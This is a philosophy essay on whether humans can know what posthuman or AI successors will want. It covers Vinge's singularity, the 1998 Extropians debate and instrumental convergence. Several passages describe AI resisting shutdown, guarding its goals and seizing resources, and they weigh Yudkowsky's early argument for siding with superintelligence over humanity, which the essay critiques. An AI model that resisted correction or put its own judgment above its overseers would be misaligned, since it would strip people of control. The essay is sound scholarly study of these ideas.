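# Trusting posthuman successors or preserving oneself: can we know what our descendants will want?

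## The worry and the argument behind it

The problem of posthuman succession is who or what should control the far future once present humans no longer do. A successor is any agent or population that gains that control. A posthuman is a being that came from humans or human technology but has capacities far outside the human range. The modern dispute took shape in the 1990s around a claim by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that a posthuman world is unknowable to the people who come before it. Some writers would trust a successor under the right conditions. Others answer that nobody can know what a mind so different from ours would want, and they would rather go on living themselves than depend on it.

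The possible heirs in these arguments are human descendants, machines, hybrids of the two, and aliens. Most people probably assume, without much thought, that the future will go to human descendants. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in his Tanner Lectures, denies that anyone survives biological death but takes for granted that other people will go on living after he dies, and he is willing to call that an afterlife. Machines that humans build are a newer candidate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to four speakers the argument that AI could carry Earth-origin life beyond Earth. One step in that argument is that future generations might be people, machines or hybrids. An alien species could also inherit the future if humanity died out and that species spread into the space it left.

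The remaining heir is oneself, since a person now alive might still be around in the far future if medicine stops ageing or if uploading allows her mind to run on a computer. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains why uploading attracts transhumanists, people who want technology to lift the limits of human biology. Brains decay after a few decades, but a mind on a computer could have backups. Self-continuity is the survival of a particular present person, through whatever relation makes a later being count as her.

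These kinds of heir overlap. Under the Transhumanist FAQ's definition, which Weir adopts, posthumans could be wholly synthetic intelligences, enhanced uploads, or biological humans who have accumulated many augmentations. A posthuman could therefore be a machine, someone's distant descendant, or the person who chose to be enhanced.

### The argument

People who would rather continue themselves seldom lay out their reasoning in steps. Set out that way, it comes to something like this:

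1. No one alive today can know the motives of far-future successors.
2. No one should hand control that they cannot take back to an agent whose motives they cannot know.
3. One's own continued self is exempt, either because one does know its motives or because it is oneself.
4. So one should prefer to continue oneself.

Premise 2 demands more caution than people ordinarily practise, though it sounds like common sense. People often trust near-strangers, such as a surgeon they met that morning. They can do so because the arrangement ends and they can go to court if things go wrong. Control over the far future has no such safeguards, which is why the premise covers only control that one cannot take back. Even with that restriction, it is too strong as an absolute rule, because someone who rejects every unfamiliar heir may end up with no heir, which could be worse. A defender does better to treat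 premise 2 as a strong presumption, but must then specify how much it would take to override it.

Premise 1 does not settle the question without premise 2. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes, and rejects, an argument that humans should stand aside and let AI follow "a destiny which only it will increasingly be able to understand". In that argument, the machines' obscurity is part of the case for deferring to them. People can therefore treat the same ignorance as a reason to refuse or to defer. They disagree about how to act in ignorance, so evidence that the ignorance is real cannot resolve their disagreement.

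### Three things that understanding a mind can mean

Premise 1 is harder to assess than it looks, because people use "understand" for at least three different achievements.

One is predicting what someone will do, which is possible without knowing what they want. A woman may know that her neighbour leaves the house at ten past seven every morning and comes back at noon on Fridays, but have no idea what he does in between or why.

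Another is being able to state what an agent wants. A patient who knows no medicine can say exactly what the surgeon wants to do, which is to take out his appendix and keep him alive, but he could not predict one of her next ten movements. So a person can know an agent's goal without being able to foresee the steps towards it, and this will happen more often the more skilled the agent is.

The last is grasping why the agent cares, or what its experience is like. A woman with no ear for music may have a friend who spends his savings on opera. She can predict that he will buy the tickets and state what he wants, but she cannot see why anyone would want it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the classic account of the difficulty of grasping another creature's experience in a 1974 article on bats. He wrote that a creature is conscious just when there is "something that it is like" to be it. The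 Ethics Centre's *What is it like to be a bat?* summarises the difficulty. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor sight, finding her way by high-frequency sound and hanging upside down all day, but this tells her only what it would be like for her to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

The bat gives premise 1 very little support. People who cannot imagine echolocation from the inside still know that the bat is after insects. Nagel himself doubted that the existence of conscious experience in an organism implies anything about how it behaves. If he was right, people could be unable to imagine a mind from the inside and still learn a fair amount about its goals and behavior by studying it. Premise 2 concerns motives, so premise 1 has to establish that we cannot know what successors want, not just that we cannot predict their methods or imagine their inner lives.

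The argument depends on something close to strong unknowability, the claim that humans could not understand posthuman motives even with time, evidence and explanation. Weak unknowability is the claim that these motives are harder to understand than human ones, but that we could still partly understand them. If only the weak claim is true, the sensible response to an unfamiliar successor might be to find out more before handing anything over.

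People often confuse these kinds of ignorance with not knowing how to evaluate a posthuman future. Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, concluded that assessing the ethical desirability of such a future is "close to impossible". Someone could know what posthumans want and still have no idea whether a world arranged to suit them would be good.

### Values and how they change

"What a successor wants" can mean its final values, which it wants for their own sake, or its instrumental values, which it wants as a means to something else. Suppose a man takes a job for the salary, wants the salary to pay the rent, and rents a particular flat to be near his daughter. Being near her is his final value, and the rest are instrumental. Instrumental values are easier to guess, even in a stranger, because almost anyone with long-term plans will want to stay alive and have resources. Premise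 1 is plausible mainly as a claim about final values, which also determine what a successor does with the future once it has secured it.

Value drift is a change over time in the final values of a person, culture or lineage that happens without anyone showing that the old values were mistaken. This definition excludes learning. A woman who stops eating pork after finding out how farms treat pigs is applying a concern for animals that she already had to a new fact. But a man's values have drifted if he finds at sixty that he no longer cares about the friends of his youth, though they have done nothing to deserve it.

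Machines' values could drift too. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) expects that the moral code of an artificial superintelligence will probably move away from whatever its makers put into it, perhaps dramatically, and adds that this may be desirable. Whether a change of values counts as a loss depends partly on whether the people who held the earlier values would have endorsed it on reflection, meaning with full information and after careful thought. They might have endorsed some drift, and someone who objects to all drift as such would have to object to that drift as well.

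Aligned AI would not necessarily solve the whole problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. As long as the operators stay in charge, such an AI is closer to an employee than to an heir. The definition leaves open what the AI would do with the future if those people no longer had a say.

### Identity and continuity

Premise 3 contains two reasons for exempting one's own future self. They are easy to mistake for one because they usually occur together in ordinary life. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case that lets us consider them separately.

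In the story that opens Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a man travels to Mars by Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The information goes to Mars by radio, and a machine there builds an exact replica out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some readers think this is just a fast way to travel. Others think the traveller died and somebody exactly like him is now on Mars.

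Parfit then imagines a new scanner that records the blueprint without destroying the body but damages the heart, and the man on Earth learns that he has a few days to live. He talks to his replica on Mars over a video link. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book, and can keep the promise because he has all the drafts and intentions. Yet the two are plainly different people, since the replica feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself.

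The replica is psychologically continuous with the original person but not identical to them, in the sense of being one and the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong psychological connectedness, where connectedness consists of large numbers of direct links such as memories, intentions, beliefs, desires and similarity of character. Parfit concludes that people have reason to care about continuity, not identity. He argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

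Parfit's main argument is about branching, and Weir restates it for uploads. Suppose that a person survives whenever her psychology continues. If a technician copies her mind onto one computer, the upload is her. If he copies it onto two, the uploads cannot both be her, since they are not identical with each other. Neither has a better claim to be her than the other, so it seems that neither is. She would then survive when the first computer is switched on and cease to exist when the second is. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks of a similar case, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of one brain into two bodies. He answers that it is not a failure, because although the person has, strictly speaking, ceased to exist, she has lost nothing worth caring about.

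This is awkward for anyone who accepts premise 3 because they think the later being is them. According to Weir, Parfit thought that continuity deserves only a modest part of the concern people normally have for their own survival, and less as the links weaken. Weir argues that transhumanists who hope to reach the far future by uploading therefore seem to need two conflicting views of identity. Their strong desire to survive as posthumans makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact beyond any pattern of psychology or matter, but their belief that an upload would be them makes sense only if identity is nothing more than such a pattern. Weir finds the standard responses either unsatisfactory or available only to a much more moderate transhumanism.

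Philosophers disagree widely about personal identity. In a 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 43.7% of respondents accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of it. Asked about a teletransporter that uses new matter, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% death. For uploading, 27.5% chose survival and 54.2% death. This disagreement suggests that someone who plans to live for centuries on a computer should not treat "it will be me" as the safe premise in the argument, though a survey can't settle the metaphysical question.

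The other ground for premise 3, that one knows one's own motives, needs more than continuity. The Stanford entry retells a case from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A boy of ten steals apples. At forty he is an officer who captures an enemy standard and still remembers stealing the apples. At eighty he is a general who remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the apples. An unbroken chain of memories still connects him to the boy. Intentions and desires can also be lost gradually, so a later self might be fully continuous with a present person and share none of her aims. *Eigenism* (2026), a work on ethics for humans and AI, says that someone who becomes unrecognisable by abandoning her values, projects or relationships leaves her future to a "moral stranger". Premise 3 assumes that a self who lived into the far future would not end up like that, but whether this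 is true depends on how people change over very long lives.

Everyday speech hides the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that when people ask whether someone is "still the same person" after a great change, they usually mean the same sort of person and assume that she still exists. A distant self could still exist without being the same sort of person, and what she would do with the future depends on the sort of person she is.

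### Bad successors and successors who are not us

One objection to posthuman heirs, that they would not be us, does not depend on premise 1. *Why I am not a successionist* illustrates it with a thought experiment. (Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI or posthumans to replace humanity.) Imagine that chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas became very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. The paper stipulates that the llamas are good and still objects. It would accept extremely gradual change, in which each generation endorses the next and nobody replaces anybody at a particular moment.

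Strong evidence that successors would be kind ought to reassure someone who fears they may be bad, but it doesn't answer the llama objection. Both attitudes can be reasonable because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out, it could be good to be posthuman even if it were not good for us to become posthuman. A future full of splendid lives may not benefit the people it replaces.

If "it is oneself" is reason enough to prefer one's own continuation, the numbered argument doesn't need premises 1 and 2, because one would have that reason even if one knew every successor's motives. The preference would also count against human descendants, who are not oneself either. Most critics of successionism mean humanity when they say "us", so they would accept their great-grandchildren as successors, whereas someone who wants to live forever means only one person.

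A preference of this sort is also hard to pass on to others. In *There are two moral worldviews*, an exchange on the web forum LessWrong, one writer says he values his own family above other people's but would find it weird to tell others to prefer his too. The same holds for a preference for oneself. Each person would favour someone different, so anyone who hopes to persuade others about who should inherit has to go back to premises 1 and 2.

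## Vinge's singularity and the 1998 debate on understanding posthumans

The best-known modern version of Premise 1 comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper that Vernor Vinge prepared for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The new minds might be computers, networks that had become intelligent, people closely linked to machines, or people with biologically enhanced brains. Any of them could then design something smarter. Vinge called this event a singularity, a word that mathematicians and physicists use for a point where a smooth, simple model breaks down.

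Vinge also thought that people's models of the future would break down at the singularity. Science fiction writers who tried to get the technology right may have noticed this first. They had once set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" only decades away. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for *Wired*, Vinge said more bluntly that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He thought this might be why nobody had met any aliens, since advanced civilisations might have become too weird to interact with.

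### The goldfish and Mark Twain

Vinge rested the claim largely on analogies with animals. He mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees in his 1993 paper, and his famous goldfish example comes from interviews. He liked to say that Mark Twain, brought to the present by time machine, would understand it in a day or two and probably have a very good time, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

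Our world would puzzle Twain only until someone explained it, so for him it is weakly unknowable. It is strongly unknowable to the goldfish, because no explanation would help. Vinge claimed that posthumans would be unknowable to humans in this strong sense.

Vinge called a speeded-up human mind "weakly superhuman", and he did not think speed alone would make a mind strongly superhuman. His paper imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Strongly superhuman minds, as he imagined them, would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought an era of such minds would be too different to fit the ordinary frame of good and evil, which assumes separate minds that communicate slowly.

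That is a lot to claim about a future supposedly hidden behind an opaque wall. Vinge even suggested an ethical rule that might apply there, which he remembered from the statistician I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. These guesses may all be wrong, but a goldfish could not form such guesses about us.

### Hanson's threshold

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly, so he set up a debate, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, where transhumanists discussed the future. In his replies, Vinge remarked that people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone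 could build a mind equal to a human one. Hanson's commentators objected most often to the claim that we cannot know what comes after the singularity.

In his own comment, Hanson argued that a creature's ability to understand other minds depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and then on how much it knows about minds in general. He did not think creatures form a single ranking of intelligence in which each is unable to understand any creature well above it. Humans became able to think abstractly when they acquired general language, which lets them express a huge range of claims, including claims about things they have never met. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and the size of the gap between them and us matters little.

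Hanson argued that the threshold is separate from general cleverness because some really stupid computer programs can understand almost anything that a person explains in enough detail. Posthumans might turn out to need new concepts of mind, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to us. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson had made a similar complaint on the list that July, writing in *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) that if a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, this would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind".

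The threshold argument does apply to motives. A creature with general language can form the thought "this agent wants to preserve every species of beetle" about any agent, and can understand what an agent wants if told. But it may still not know which motive an agent has, just as someone fluent in Russian can understand any letter written in Russian without knowing what is in the one on her neighbour's table. Hanson's argument therefore counts against strong unknowability but not against the weak claim. It also does little to show that such a creature could grasp why an agent cares. A program can store "people enjoy opera" as a logical formula, but hardly anybody would say that it understands why they enjoy it.

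Another threshold may lie above language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in the debate for siding with superintelligence, made this argument against Hanson on the list later that year. He wrote that no fish could have predicted an ape, and no Neanderthal could have predicted a Cro-Magnon. Each jump went beyond what earlier minds could imagine, and it would be odd if ours were the last.

This is a fair reason not to be sure that Hanson's threshold is the only one, but it has two weaknesses as an argument for strong unknowability. First, most of the creatures on Yudkowsky's list had little or no language, so their failures are what we would expect if Hanson is right. Second, predicting a new kind of mind is much harder than understanding one that already exists.

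### Sullivan's universal computers

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following rules. One version, the universal machine, can carry out any procedure that any other such machine can, given the right instructions and enough tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, this covers everything that anyone could compute by following definite steps. Ordinary computers are also universal, apart from their limited memory.

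Sullivan said that many humans seem to be universal too, or at least able to act that way, so a superhuman mind could differ from a human one in speed and memory without differing in kind. He compared the gap to the one between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the difference between any computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no evidence of anything that far above us. He concluded that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", though he called this conclusion very vague. In his view, a broad-minded person, given time and data, could understand anything a superhuman mind could do.

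Sullivan also responded to the idea that posthumans would begin where our best thinkers leave off, comparing a posthuman that found all our most advanced theorems obvious, because its makers had wired them in, to a dog with a few numbers built into its brain. Humans got past the numbers they were born with by abstraction, so a mind born knowing about infinite numbers would not necessarily be more profound than the mathematicians who worked them out. It could explore further and faster from there, but a human with enough time and the desire to learn could still understand what it found.

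On this view, speeding up Vinge's dog would give no human insight because a dog is not universal. Since humans are universal, a speeded-up human might eventually reach any insight that a posthuman could. If Sullivan was right, there would be none of the strong superhumanity Vinge described, only a very large amount of the weak kind.

One problem with the argument is the phrase "given time". If a posthuman's deliberation took 10^20 steps and a person followed it on paper at one step per second, she would finish in about three trillion years. Even then, she might not understand it, because carrying out the steps of a calculation is not the same as seeing what it is about. A clerk can work through a long tax formula correctly without knowing why the law contains it. Universality guarantees that a person could in principle reproduce what a posthuman computes. This is a strong result about prediction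 but a weaker one about motives, and it does not cover what the posthuman's experience is like.

Even so, a motive may be much easier to state than the reasoning that serves it. No grandmaster can follow the millions of positions a chess program examines, but a child can say that it is trying to win. Sullivan's time limit matters much less if posthuman goals are this simple. But if they are as tangled as human goals, a correct statement of them might fill a library, and people would be relying on a summary.

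Sullivan admitted that, if he was mistaken, he might never know it. He had made the same argument on the list in 1996, and in the thread *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky* someone joked in reply that they had a totally irrefutable answer, which the message was unfortunately too early to contain. The joke illustrates the difficulty in defending strong unknowability, because a person who gave an example of a thought that humans could never understand would not understand it either.

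### What insects get right about people

Hal Finney, a regular on the list, accepted the common claim that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. But Finney (1998) pointed out that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand humans proves little. A fairer comparison would look at something insects can do. Evolution has given them a rough model of the world, which steers a butterfly towards flowers and away from predators. Finney asked whether that model also works for people, at the same level of detail as for everything else.

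He thought a butterfly does fairly well by treating a human as a large animal to avoid, since some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time. Humans might similarly predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

This reply has less to do with motives than any other in the debate. The butterfly does not know whether the person coming towards it is a collector or a passer-by. It predicts movement, which is the first of the three kinds of understanding, and this is enough for most of a butterfly's purposes. But premise 2 is about control that no one can take back. An insect's rule of thumb can work for a million years and then fail when someone decides to pave the meadow, which the insect could not have predicted from dodging people.

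The rules also took a great many generations of natural selection to get right, during which lice with bad models of humans died. People dealing with the first posthumans would have no such history to draw on.

### Bostrom's three claims and the track hypothesis

Nick Bostrom began by distinguishing three claims in the word "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create artificial intelligence beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but someone could accept the first two and reject Unpredictability, which was roughly Bostrom's position. He thought it unfortunate that people had included Unpredictability in the definition, because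 it tended to create a mental block.

Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation that spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He rejected Vinge's explanation for the missing aliens because a civilisation that had spread like this would be hard to overlook, however weird it was. He also argued that if several independent superintelligences competed with one another, economics should help us predict some of their behaviour. Both predictions are only about behaviour, so an astronomer who saw a colonisation wave coming would not know whether it carried hospitals or prisons.

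His longer argument does concern final values. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans will create the superintelligences that govern the later world, or will turn into them, so humans can influence what those minds value.
2. If nobody makes a serious mistake, a superintelligence will have the values of its creators.
3. It will not then change its most fundamental values. The idea that any sufficiently clever being will rebel and choose a worthier goal is at most a fact about human psychology.
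4. Because its technology will be so advanced, it will be able to make the world fit those values.
5. So the way to predict the later world is to work out what the people who create superintelligence will value.

Bostrom called the result the track hypothesis. Only a fairly small number of values are likely to be common among the most influential people at that time. Each value has an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Once history is on a track toward one of these end states, it continues until it gets there. Bostrom said that a superintelligence could want to turn the universe into park benches, but that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did.

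Bostrom held that people could usefully predict much of what posthumans would do and how they would think, even if the final outcome was beyond picturing. People might know that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible, yet be unable to calculate which physical structures would contain the most or imagine what such pleasure would feel like. In this sense, he allowed, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The bat example makes the same distinction between predicting what a creature will do and imagining its experience.

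The track hypothesis was the only reply in 1998 that offered a way to find out what a particular successor would want. Hanson and Sullivan argued that humans could understand its motives if they had enough information, and Bostrom said where to look for that information. But the hypothesis depends heavily on nobody making "a serious mistake", which Bostrom treated as a side condition at the time. By his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the difficulty of giving a machine the values its makers intended had become one of his main subjects. Step 3 is also open to dispute, since Van Belle, for one, expects a superintelligence to drift away from whatever its makers put in.

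The hypothesis also works much better for machines than for human descendants or aliens. People can ask a machine's makers what they want. For human descendants ten thousand generations from now, there will be no single moment when somebody sets their values. Aliens will have had such a moment only if they built machines of their own, and even then nobody on Earth could interview the builders.

### What strong unknowability does to premise 2

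Bostrom made another point, almost in passing, that weakens the argument for preserving oneself more than any of his predictions do. If people really could know nothing about the world after the singularity, he wrote, they would have no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way, because they could not anticipate how their actions now would affect it.

Premise 2 is itself advice about steering the future. Suppose that a woman must choose between handing control to some successor and refusing. Each choice has consequences that she can foresee, on the near side of Vinge's wall, and others beyond it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented, explained that an event is predictable to the extent that we do not assign the same probability to every outcome. If she can predict nothing beyond the wall, she has no grounds for thinking that things are more likely to go well there after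 one choice than after the other. Writing V for the value of everything beyond the wall, this gives

E[V | hand over] = E[V | refuse].

The two terms cancel, so the decision depends only on the near-term consequences. These might well favour handing over. The successor could promise to cure most diseases in its first ten years, and she would have nothing to weigh against that.

She could reply that a successor with unknown motives is more likely to do harm than good. That may be true, but it is a belief about how the successor will behave, so she cannot hold it and still accept strong unknowability. She might instead say that she dislikes gambling when she does not know the odds. Many people, offered a prize for drawing a red ball, would rather draw from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than from one with a hundred red and black balls in an unknown mixture. She can dislike unknown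 odds without knowing anything about the successor, and this dislike may be the best support for premise 2 available to someone who accepts strong unknowability.

But it only helps if one option has known odds, like the fifty-fifty urn. Refusing one successor does not provide such an option if another takes over a century later. Whoever keeps control has to remain understandable to humans for good. In premise 3, that person is supposed to be oneself, but Vinge doubted that a mind could live indefinitely without outgrowing the person it started as.

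Strong unknowability also makes it harder to soften premise 2 into a presumption that enough evidence could override. If humans could never understand a successor's motives, no evidence about those motives could count in its favour, and the presumption would become the absolute rule again, except where the alternatives are terrible. Under weak unknowability, evidence could still override the presumption. A person who wants to use premise 2 sensibly therefore has a reason to hope that the strong form of premise 1 is false.

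### What Vinge conceded

Vinge replied amicably to the commentators and conceded a good deal. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way.

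He still held the strong claim, but as an intuition. In a post of 19 September, he explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", another list member's term. He thought "horizon" suggested the kind of change that people had coped with before because the human mind is flexible. He thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or between a goldfish and a human, though he put a smiley after the goldfish comparison.

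Vinge also described a kind of superhuman that he found increasingly plausible and that did not depend on the strong claim. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman might have the same arrangement on a much larger scale. The self-aware part would make the decisions and be no deeper than a person, but it would act on extraordinarily good hunches from an enormous unconscious part.

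This would encourage premise 1's opponents if motives belonged to the part at the top, because humans could then talk to that part much as they talk to one another. But it is not obvious that motives do belong there. A man who dislikes a job applicant on a hunch can sincerely explain his dislike with a reason that had nothing to do with it. Similarly, a superhuman of Vinge's kind might accurately tell people what it believed it wanted, while something that neither it nor they could inspect determined what it did.

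Hanson thought the concessions nearly ended the dispute over knowledge. In *Singularity* (Hanson 1998), a post to the list on 7 September, he said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that it is very hard to envision what our descendants will be like after another billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge expected changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman minds.

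If Hanson was right about this, the difficulty of knowing successors applies to human descendants as well as machines, once enough generations have passed. In a fast transition, people now alive would face this difficulty themselves, with little time to ask questions. Each generation could get to know the next in a slow transition, but people alive today still could not see the end of it.

Vinge continued to hold both views. In a 2008 interview with Orban (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*), he said he was probably more convinced than most people that we can't see beyond the singularity, and he brought up the goldfish again. In the same answer, he said that what humanity does beforehand is clearly important to the outcome, especially if the transition takes years. He had told Hanson in 1998 that, if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans was "a matter of life and death". Speculation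 could hardly matter that much unless some of it had a chance of being right. The philosopher David Roden later developed a more careful version of the claim.

### Predicting means without knowing ends

Ten years after the debate, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way to predict some of what a mind will want without knowing its final values. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) considers a robot built to play chess. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off and would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to get more. If a technician changed its goal to draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, so it has a reason to stop the technician. A robot that wanted to cure malaria would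 have the same three reasons.

Bostrom developed this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost any goal. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The 1998 prediction of a colonisation wave was an earlier example of this reasoning, since nearly any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy.

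Unlike Finney's insects, convergence concerns motives, but these are instrumental. It lets people state part of what a successor would want, but it may help them very little in predicting what the successor would do. Bostrom himself warned that a superintelligence could pursue these intermediate goals by methods no one had thought of. Convergence also doesn't distinguish the successors people would welcome from those they would dread, because one that wanted a galaxy full of happy children and one that wanted a galaxy full of park benches would begin in much the same way.

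The argument still supports premise 2 in a way that strong unknowability cannot. If a successor with almost any goal would gather resources and resist correction, people have a definite reason to be careful about handing over control, especially when they do not know the goal. This reason depends on knowing something about unfamiliar minds, so anyone who thinks the wall is opaque cannot use it.

Critics doubt how far the convergence goes. A toy case shows why it seems so general and where it might fail. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off. If it goes right, it can later choose any one of n other outcomes. Suppose also that its preferences are random, with every ranking of the n + 1 outcomes equally likely. It will go left only if being off is its favourite, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so it goes right with probability n/(n + 1). With nine outcomes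 on the right, this is 90%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

The number depends on how one counts the outcomes and on the assumption that preferences are drawn at random. Design, evolution and training do not produce goals at random. Many goals, such as finishing the filing by lunchtime and then stopping, also do not require a galaxy's resources.

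The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Even granting that an agent's desires are random, he found only three biases in its choices: towards leaving less to chance, keeping more options open later, and preserving its existing desires. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

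The bias towards preserving desires matters most for succession. It gives some support to Bostrom's 1998 assumption that a superintelligence would keep its fundamental values. If the bias is strong enough, a successor would keep wanting whatever it wanted when it took control, so people would have to find out what that was before handing over control.

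## Yudkowsky's 1998 argument for siding with superintelligence

Most of Vinge's critics in the 1998 debate tried to show that people could know more about posthumans than he thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and not yet known for warning about the dangers of AI, instead admitted that he had no idea what superintelligences would do with humanity. They might upgrade it or take it apart for spare atoms. He said he would balance the interests of both sides for as long as he could, but warned that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them".

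Yudkowsky expected human bodies and civilisation to vanish even if people somehow survived, and he thought it was a mistake to ask what life would be like afterwards. So he accepted something close to premise 1 and rejected premise 2.

### Why he trusted minds he could not understand

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a few compressed lines. Spelled out, they go roughly like this:

1. Moral questions have true answers.
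2. The more intelligent a mind is, the better it is at finding them.
3. A mind that finds them is moved to act on them.
4. So if there is a sound objection to what superintelligences are doing, they will find it themselves and stop.
5. So if it comes to a conflict between them and us, we should side with them.

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning even to extermination. If superintelligences exterminated someone, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim would agree to die if she were as intelligent as they were.

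A chess player may trust a computer's advice to give up a rook without seeing the reason for it, because she knows that the computer finds good moves more often than she does. But the computer looks for winning moves because its programmers built it to win, and Yudkowsky did not want programmers to give a superintelligence its goals. He thought that would be "a hideously bad idea", because an AI told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans. He wanted an AI whose goals rested on logic alone. Its goals would then have to come from the truth about morality rather than from its programmers.

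Yudkowsky claimed to know one thing about the successors' final values, that they would want whatever is truly good. A woman can similarly know that her brother will vote for the most honest candidate without knowing who that is. If Yudkowsky was right, he had a reason to expect a good outcome beyond Vinge's wall, and Bostrom's point that people who know nothing about the far side have no reason to steer towards it would not apply to him.

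The victim's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If a pill made everyone who took it approve of it, their approval would be no evidence about whether anyone else should take it. The victim's agreement would be strong evidence if becoming superintelligent only gave her new information, but it might be no better than the pill-takers' approval if the change also altered what she cared about.

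Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and took this as a reason to be careful. He noted that Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both good and more or less inevitable, and that the same two claims appear in many of the most persuasive ideologies, where they are sometimes true and sometimes not.

### If morality is not a matter of truth

Yudkowsky knew he was assuming that moral questions are questions of truth. The alternative, he wrote, was that morality is arbitrary, depends on the observer and comes from evolution rather than logic. In that case, he "could be suicidally wrong", although he thought immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

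He had a further reason for discounting this possibility, which he reconstructed a decade or so later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay about his own mistakes. In 1997 he had argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that case drops out of the calculation. Let p be the probability that there are moral truths of the kind he had in mind, and G the gain from having superintelligences to find them and act on them. The expected gain from building them is then

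pG + (1 − p) × 0 = pG,

which is positive however small p is. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which any chance that God exists is enough to make belief the better bet.

The sum leaves out the possibility that things might matter to people because people care about them, even if no argument could make every possible mind care. Call the probability of this r, and let L be what humans would lose, by their own lights, if superintelligences used them for spare atoms. The expected gain is then pG − rL, which may well be negative. Yudkowsky had noticed this case and said that in it he could be suicidally wrong. He set it aside by ruling that "rational goals, even hypothetical rational goals" take precedence over arbitrary ones, which amounts to counting L as nothing beside G. But a mother who becomes convinced that her love for her children is a product of evolution has no obvious reason to start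 counting their deaths as nothing.

Even if there are moral truths, intelligence may not be enough to find them. A man who sees only in shades of grey could become the world's leading expert on light and still be unable to judge which colours look good together. Similarly, if recognising that pain is bad requires having felt it, a mind that could not suffer might fail to recognise this even if it were brilliant at everything else.

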